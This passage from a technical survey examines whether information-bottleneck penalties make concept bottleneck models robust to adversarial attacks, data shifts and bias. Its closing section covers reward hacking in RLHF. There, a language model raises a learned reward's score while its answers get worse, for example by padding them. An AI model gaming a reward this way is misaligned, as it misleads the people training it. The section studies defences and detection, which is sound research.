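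The table shows how often each model kept its original answer. Accuracy starts at 100% because the test uses only pictures on which both models agree and treats their shared answer as correct.

| Attack | Size | Ordinary network | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent space | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept space | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept space | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

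The CBM withstood latent-space attacks better and concept-space attacks worse. The clearest difference is its 15.5-point advantage under the stronger latent-space attack. The figures move in half-point steps, so each probably comes from about 200 pictures, and the three-point gap in the last row could easily be chance. The attack works through the generator and the classifier together, so it is tailored to the models it tests. Zhang and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. It raised the CBM's accuracy under the stronger latent-space attack from 23.5% to 33.5%.

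The CBM may score as less robust partly because the test counts any changed answer as an error, even when the answer should change. If an attack turns a white belly red, the picture may now show a different species, and a model that relies on concepts should respond to that. The latent-space results have a similar problem, because a new latent code can also produce a different bird.

Other measurements in the same study don't support a general advantage for the CBM. When the changes were random rather than chosen, the CBM changed its answer slightly more often than the ordinary network at all nine noise levels on the bird data, but only one of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Smoothing can also certify a radius within which no latent change alters the majority vote. At a noise level of 0.10, the average certified radius was 0.103 for the ordinary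 network and 0.092 for the CBM.

The comparison also depends on the task and the underlying network. On RIVAL-10, a collection of everyday objects and animals, both models were almost perfectly stable until the researchers added ten classes that resembled the existing ones. With a ResNet-50, the CBM then changed its answer less often than the ordinary network at one level of latent noise, 7.4% of the time compared with 9.9%. With a DenseNet-161, the CBM changed its answer more often, 12.2% of the time compared with 9.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept layer changes where a model is sensitive. Their results can't show how a concept layer affects robustness to pixel attacks, which they didn't run, or how it affects CBMs whose image network is trained together with the concepts.

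### Limiting movement and limiting information

These defences act at different points between the photograph and the answer. Adversarial training limits how far ĉ moves when x changes slightly. SPECTRA is meant to keep the output of f stable under larger movements of ĉ, and RNPC combines attributes so that correct ones can outweigh incorrect ones. An information penalty limits how much information ĉ contains about x. The earlier pixel example showed that this differs from how easily ĉ moves.

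The difference matters for the leaking "red wing" score. Adversarial training, as Sinha and colleagues used it, compares the attacked score with the true label, 1. Lowering the score from 0.91 to 0.83 raises the concept loss by only 0.13 bits, so training only weakly discourages this change, even though it is enough to switch the answer from species A to species B. A strong MCBM penalty would instead give both species the same average score. The change would then no longer affect the answer, because f couldn't use the score to tell the species apart.

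The MCBM penalty has the opposite weakness, because it covers only natural photographs. Even if it works perfectly, so that every red-winged bird scores 3 and every other bird −3, altering a photograph might still move the score from 3 to −3. Adversarial training penalises such changes directly. Neither method clearly fixes the traffic-sign shortcut. The MCBM penalty would miss it, just as it misses a marsh that appears behind every red-winged bird, and Chen and Zhao's adversarial training reduced the problem without eliminating it.

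This makes the two approaches natural to combine, but these studies don't show how they would work together. Sinha and colleagues, Chen and Zhao, Sridhar, and Zhang and colleagues did not train any model with an information penalty. Sridhar mentions the information bottleneck as a direction for future work. Rasheed and colleagues use the information bottleneck to explain their results, but they compared CBMs with ordinary networks, with and without adversarial training.

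### What the concept layer contributes by itself

A model with a concept layer still contains the part that is easiest to attack, the function g. This is an image network, so it can still react sharply to small changes in its input. Sinha and colleagues could erase more than half of the bird concepts in every undefended model, which shows that readable concepts are not necessarily stable.

The layer can still expose an attack, provided that f has no hidden detail to use and somebody checks the concepts against the photograph. It can also make an attack harder, because the attacker may have to alter several concepts to change the predicted class. The number depends on the classes, and one is enough for two birds that differ only in wing colour.

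## Have information penalties protected networks from attacks, data shifts and reward hacking?

Almost all the evidence comes from ordinary hidden layers, whose numbers have no assigned meaning, rather than concept layers. In those networks, information penalties looked like a strong defence against adversarial attacks until researchers tried stronger attacks. The penalties can help a network ignore a misleading background, but only under certain conditions. In simulations, they kept language models from exploiting flaws in a learned reward.

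These results matter for concept layers because the penalties are nearly the same. The IB_E version of the CIBM adds noise to its scores and penalises I(x;ĉ), as the variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues does. The MCBM penalty closely matches another method, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB). CEB learns a target μ_y for each class y, adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the representation's mean μ(x), and penalises

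e^(−ρ) · ‖μ(x) − μ_y‖² / 2

where a smaller ρ means stronger compression. If a concept label takes the place of the class, and +3 or −3 takes the place of the learned target, this is the MCBM's squared error.

The effect of an information penalty may differ in size between ordinary hidden layers and concept layers. A concept layer has to predict every labelled concept, so training often can't compress it as far as a layer that only has to predict the class. A concept layer also shows people its concepts, unlike an ordinary hidden layer, so an attacker can change what they read.

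### How the early gains disappeared

Alemi and colleagues reported in 2016 that models trained with VIB resisted the attacks of the time better than ordinarily trained models. According to Korshunova and colleagues, Fischer and Alemi went further in 2020, reporting that CEB models withstood a standard attack better than adversarially trained ones and lost no accuracy on ordinary images. If this were right, a model could gain robustness without training on attacked images. But nobody had a clear explanation for the gain, so Korshunova and colleagues tested both methods again.

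The simplest attack they used, the fast gradient sign attack (FGS), takes a single step. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the image within ε of the original. It starts from a random point near the original, and the attacker can restart it from other points. The model resists the attack on an image only if every run fails.

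Both attacks rely on the gradient to point towards an error. Gradient obfuscation occurs when a defence hides this direction but leaves the error within reach. For example, the loss might be flat around the original image and rise steeply a short distance away. An attacker who starts at the original image gets no useful direction, but one who starts near the steep part does. If each random start has a 5% chance of finding an error, the image still looks safe 95% of the time after one start, but only 0.6% of the time after 100 independent starts.

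On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, VIB greatly improved accuracy under FGS, as in the original work. But at ε = 0.5 an attack can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should exceed the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits. Some VIB models did, which means that following their gradients had not led the attack to the most damaging change. Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with 40 steps and ε = 0.2. As they added restarts, the VIB models' accuracy under attack fell to zero.

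They tested CEB on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, with ten training runs for each setting. Under PGD with one start, even some undefended networks beat an adversarially trained network with a published accuracy of 45.8%. An undefended network should not do this, so the result cast doubt on the attack. More restarts again lowered the accuracy considerably.

The researchers then combined two stronger sets of attacks, AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which use several loss functions and up to 200 steps. Accuracy fell to zero for all the undefended networks. The CEB results varied widely between training runs, and the best model kept 15.8% accuracy, compared with over 90% on ordinary images. Plots of this model's loss around a test image showed large flat areas, unlike the smooth slopes typical of adversarially trained networks.

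Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models, probably because of gradient obfuscation. Under the strongest attack, some CEB models did clearly better than undefended ones, but other runs with the same settings did not. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, or rule out that the attack had missed errors in the better models. They call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks offer any gain.

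A similar dispute arose over autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Camuto and colleagues found that a stronger information penalty made autoencoders more robust, but Kuzina and colleagues challenged this using other measures. Cemgil and colleagues attributed the weakness to the training objective, which doesn't control how the encoder handles inputs unlike its training data. The MCBM penalty has the same gap because it covers only natural photographs.

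### Do the later methods pass a harder test?

Given these results, a good score under one attack is not enough to support a claim of robustness. Tests should include an attack with several steps and restarts, and adding steps should not make it weaker. They should also include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, blamed the random noise in earlier methods for their poor resistance to attacks. Their own method, AIB, estimates information with a second network T. This network receives an image and a representation, and learns to give high values to true pairs and low values to mismatched ones:

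I(x;ĉ) = max over T of [average of T over true pairs − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)]

The main network learns to make the pairs harder to match, so "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to attacked images. The formula is exact only for the best possible T. A weaker T gives too low a value, so a falling estimate doesn't prove that the information is falling. To save computation, the method also considers only the pixels that most affect the representation, which can lower the estimate further.

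Under FGS with ε = 0.1, AIB kept 72% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 16% for VIB and 8% for ordinary training. Zhai and Zhang's results include exceptions to their claim that AIB performs best on every dataset and attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, AIB kept 41.8% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for dropout, a common way to reduce memorisation by switching off random parts of a network during training. Dropout includes no information penalty.

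FGS and its targeted version are weak tests, for the reasons that Korshunova and colleagues give. Zhai and Zhang also used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. AIB required the largest changes on all three datasets. But DeepFool also follows gradients, so if they are obfuscated, it could miss smaller changes that would work. Zhai and Zhang did not use PGD or an adaptive attack.

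*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) cites the obfuscation problem as a motivation. Its method, CausalIB, adds further noise to VIB's hidden features and penalises the model if its estimate of a feature's effect on the answer changes with the noise. They test it with a one-step attack and 20-step PGD, and the difference is large. The table shows accuracy on FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing.

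| Method | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| VIB | 25.9% | 4.0% |
| CausalIB | 50.8% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.4% | 41.9% |

CausalIB comes within six points of adversarial training against a one-step attack but falls almost 28 points behind against a 20-step attack. It does better than VIB against both, but a reader who saw only the one-step results would greatly overestimate its robustness.

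### The 35.86% result

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023) make the strongest claim for a penalty without adversarial training, in *IB-RAR*. Their loss penalises the dependence of several hidden layers on the input and rewards their dependence on the label. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is easier to compute than mutual information but doesn't give a value in bits. They also switch off the 5% of feature channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label.

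The table shows how each part affected a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD with ten steps and a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel.

| Training | Ordinary images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.99% | 0.10% |
| Input penalty only | 41.69% | 0.16% |
| Label reward only | 91.50% | 0.06% |
| Penalty and reward | 92.03% | 12.39% |
| Penalty, reward and channel filter | 91.50% | 35.86% |

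The input penalty alone did not improve robustness and more than halved ordinary accuracy. It helped only when combined with the label reward, and adding the filter accounted for almost two thirds of the final figure. The result also depended on the network, as the full method reached only 5.37% on a ResNet18 under the same attack.

Xu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. Ordinary PGD tries to raise the classification loss, while their version tries to raise the whole training loss, including the dependence terms. It reduced the VGG16's accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%. This suggests that the ordinary attack missed useful directions because it relied on the classification loss alone, and that the dependence terms helped the adaptive attack find some of them.

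When the researchers increased the adaptive attack from 10 to 100 steps, accuracy rose from 15.38% to 22.64%. More steps should make an attack stronger, so this one was searching poorly. The network's true accuracy under attack is therefore at most 15.38%, and a better search might show that it is lower. The researchers conclude that IB-RAR is robust to the adaptive attack, but this is too generous because the network got about 85% of images wrong under the ten-step version. They did not run AutoAttack.

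The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that IB-RAR can add some robustness to adversarial training. When Xu and colleagues combined the two on the VGG16, accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 42.01% to 44.60%, and the adaptive attack did not remove the gain. On the ResNet18, the gain under ten-step PGD was only 0.3 points. Another attack on that network lowered accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%, so it barely tested robustness. Xu and colleagues say that bottleneck methods alone can't match strong adversarial training.

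In *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) report about 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. But their models also learn from attacked images, so this figure doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect. Their "implicit" bottleneck is an extra branch of the network rather than a penalty. They expect the branch's sigmoid functions to compress its input, but a sigmoid maps different inputs to different outputs, so without noise or rounding it removes no information. Connecting the branch to the main network at one, two or three points gave accuracies between 47.80% and 48.05%, so extra connections made no clear difference.

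### Attacking a penalised concept layer

Galliamov and colleagues did not test their CIBM models against attacks. As the history above shows, a quick FGS test would not be enough to establish whether the models are robust. Concept models have several features that can hide gradients from an attacker.

Rounded concept values are the clearest case. A small change to a score usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient of the answer is zero almost everywhere. A standard gradient-based attack on the answer would fail, even if a slightly larger change could turn "red wing" into "no red wing". An adaptive attacker would bypass the rounding and target the concept's logit.

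Random noise causes a different problem, because each draw gives a slightly different gradient. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, or attack the mean scores and then check the result on the noisy model. Korshunova and colleagues found that VIB's accuracy under attack depended on whether the model used noisy samples or only the means, so a test should report accuracy for the version that people would deploy.

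A natural attack on an MCBM would minimise (μ_j(x) + 3)² for a photograph of a red-winged bird, which pushes the concept score from +3 towards −3. This loss stays steep until the score is close to −3, whereas the gradient of a sigmoid has already fallen to 0.045 at a logit of 3. The test should count wrong concepts as well as wrong species.

### When compression ignores a misleading background

Hidden gradients are not a concern under a data shift, because nobody is searching for the worst image. The effect of the penalty depends on whether it favours the cue that stays reliable. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) discuss a well-known failure in which a network learned to tell cows from camels by the green pasture behind the cows. They show that whether the penalty favours the reliable cue depends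 on how much that cue reveals about the label.

Suppose an animal's shape always determines the label, with +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background is +1 for pasture and −1 for desert, and it matches the animal in 90% of training photographs. A classifier computes

score = shape + 0.5 × background

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. It makes no training errors, because the shape always outweighs the background. But suppose a new photograph shows a camel in a field three times as green as any in training. The score is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and the classifier answers "cow".

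A larger training set from more places wouldn't rule out this classifier, since it makes no errors in any of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features with the same best classifier in every training environment, doesn't rule it out either. In a similar example, Ahuja and colleagues show that many classifiers that use the background satisfy this condition.

An information penalty can distinguish the two. If the animals are equally common, the shape alone takes 1 bit. The score above also reveals whether the background matches, which takes another 0.47 bits and adds no information about the label. The penalty therefore favours dropping the background.

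As with the marshes behind the red-winged birds, this argument fails if the background matches the animal in every training photograph, because shape and background then give the same information. This was true of the background test by Koh and colleagues.

Compression can favour an unreliable cue if the reliable one doesn't fully determine the label. For example, shape might predict the label correctly 75% of the time both in training and after the data shift, while background does so 85% of the time in training and 15% after the shift.

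| Cue | Information about the label in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.19 bits | 75% | 75% |
| Background | 0.39 bits | 85% | 15% |

A model with room for only one cue should keep the more informative one, as in the earlier example of a robust and a fragile cue. Here the more informative cue is the background, and accuracy then falls from 85% to 15%.

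IRM can help here if the training data come from different places. Suppose the background predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one place and 80% in another, while the shape does so 75% of the time in both. The background's relation to the label then changes between places, but the shape's does not. Ahuja and colleagues cite tests on coloured digits that fit this pattern. IRM improved on ordinary training by 50% when the digit's shape only partly determined the label, but made no difference when the shape fully determined it.

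They therefore combine the two methods, so that the bottleneck covers the case where invariance alone fails. They prove that the combination works for linear models under certain conditions, and report that it was effective in several experiments. One strict condition for classification is that the reliable features must cover the same range in the training and test data. Without this, no method can guarantee success.

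For a concept layer, the relevant label is c_j, not the species. If every photograph clearly shows the wing, the wing colour determines the label "red wing", and an MCBM penalty should remove information about a background that matches the label only 90% of the time. But the majority-voted CUB labels also cover birds whose wings are hidden. In these photographs, a habitat that suggests the species adds information about the label, so the penalty does not push the layer to remove it. Ahuja and colleagues make a similar point about blurred objects, which people may label by looking at the background.

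Neither the CIBM nor the MCBM objective compares environments, so neither provides IRM's protection in this case. Someone with photographs from several places could add such a comparison for each concept, for example by requiring the same score to mean "red wing" in every place.

### Does reducing leakage reduce gender bias?

Shortcuts can also make a model unfair, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), Tong, Salaun and colleagues tested whether leakage in a CBM contributes to gender bias. They tried to limit the extra detail that reaches the predictor, but did not use a mutual-information penalty.

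They used 20,792 photographs from ImSitu, which labels images by activity, such as "frying" or "pedaling". Men appeared in 51.9% of the photographs overall, but within an activity the more common gender made up 61.5% on average, so a model could use a person's gender to guess the activity. The language model GPT-3 generated 1,976 concepts, most of them objects or places, and the image-and-text model CLIP scored each photograph for each one.

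To measure bias, the researchers ask how well someone could guess a person's gender from the predicted activity alone. They compare this with how well someone could guess it from the true activity labels, after adding random errors to the labels to match the model's performance. If guesses are 68% correct from the predictions and 60% correct from the adjusted labels, the model amplifies bias by 8 percentage points.

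They compared a CBM with few non-zero weights with a "top-k" CBM, which keeps only the k highest concept scores for each photograph and sets the rest to zero. They also tried adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict gender from the main model's output and trains the main model to prevent this.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy, debiased | Bias amplification, debiased |
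|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Sparse CBM | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Top-k CBM | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues report that the debiased top-k CBM had 28% less bias than the ordinary network before debiasing. Without debiasing, the top-k CBM had about 10% less. Debiasing also reduced bias in the ordinary network by 17%, so much of the 28% reduction doesn't depend on having a concept layer. The results are averages over five runs without standard deviations, and the 0.35-point difference between the two CBMs may be too small to rely on.

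The attempt to remove biased concepts is more informative about leakage. GPT-3 rated the concepts for gender bias, and Tong and colleagues removed the 46 with the highest ratings. After retraining, the model was no fairer. When they kept the original model and set those concepts to zero at test time, bias amplification fell by 0.3 points and accuracy by about 0.6. They suspect that retraining lets the model find the same information about gender in other concepts. When they trained a model to predict gender from the concepts, the most useful ones for "male" included "a necktie", as expected, but also "clay" and "a mat".

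The model used 332 concepts to classify one photograph of frying, and the 307 weakest together contributed about as much as the strongest eight. With only the strongest 25, the model answered "cooking" instead of "frying". A person who read only the strongest concepts, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", would miss a large part of what determined the answer.

The top-k filter limits how many concepts a person has to read, but hardly limits the information those concepts can carry. There are about 2²²⁰ ways to choose 30 concepts from 1,976, so the choice alone can carry up to about 220 bits, while gender takes only 1. An information penalty could limit the total more directly. But if gender helps to predict the activity, a penalty that preserves information about the activity also favours keeping information about gender. Adversarial debiasing avoids this problem by specifying gender as the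 information to remove, which requires gender labels for the training photographs.

### Can a compressed reward model resist reward hacking?

Developers often train language models to give answers that people prefer. They collect pairs of answers and ask people to choose the better one in each pair. A reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the sigmoid function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

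Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising but the answers get worse. If people in the training data often chose the longer answer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model can raise its score by padding its answers. This resembles an adaptive attack, because reinforcement learning searches for answers that this particular reward model overrates. The search uses only the scores, so it can still work when the reward model's gradients are hidden.

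Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added an information bottleneck to the reward model. Let x be the pair of answers, ĉ the reward model's internal representation and y the person's choice. The objective is to maximise

I(ĉ;y) − β I(x;ĉ|y)

so the penalty in this formula covers only information beyond the choice. In training, however, the method adds noise and compares every answer's representation with the same normal distribution, as Alemi and colleagues did. This bounds the total I(x;ĉ), so the trained version is closer to the CIBM than to the MCBM, and it also penalises information about the choice itself.

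Nobody can measure true human preference at every step of training, so the researchers simulated it with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained a language model against each one. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels.

When the language model was trained with an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the wrong labels. Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM worked better than either a reward model ensemble or a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. They also report better results with real preference data, where GPT-4 judged the answers.

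The good result with wrong labels makes sense, since a reward model can fit random mistakes only by memorising details of individual answers, which the penalty discourages. Length is harder to remove, because if longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps predict which answer is preferred, and the objective rewards the model for keeping it. The penalty removes length only if other features predict the choices well enough to make it redundant. So the researchers' claim that the bottleneck keeps only features that reflect real preferences is too strong. The simulation also can't reveal flaws that the gold model shares with the smaller models.

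Miao and colleagues also used the bottleneck to detect reward hacking. They found that when hacking set in, many answers became outliers in InfoRM's internal representation, but not in that of an ordinary reward model. Their Cluster Separation Index uses this to measure how far the answers have moved from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning. A developer can use the index to stop training early, without access to a gold score.

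*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports the same pattern with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is relative to the usual spread in each direction. If answers normally vary by 2 units in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 unit is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second. Hacked answers lay much further from the original ones than normal answers did and formed a separate group. GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, so the result shows that the distance agrees with GPT-4's judgement. Hacks that GPT-4 misses could still look normal by this measure.

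A similar check might work for an MCBM, because its scores for clear photographs should lie near +3 or −3. A score of 0 or 8 would be a reason to inspect the image. But if an attacker moved the "red wing" score from +3 to −3, it would still look normal. Detecting this change would require checking for unlikely combinations of concepts, such as webbed feet on a bird with a woodpecker's bill.
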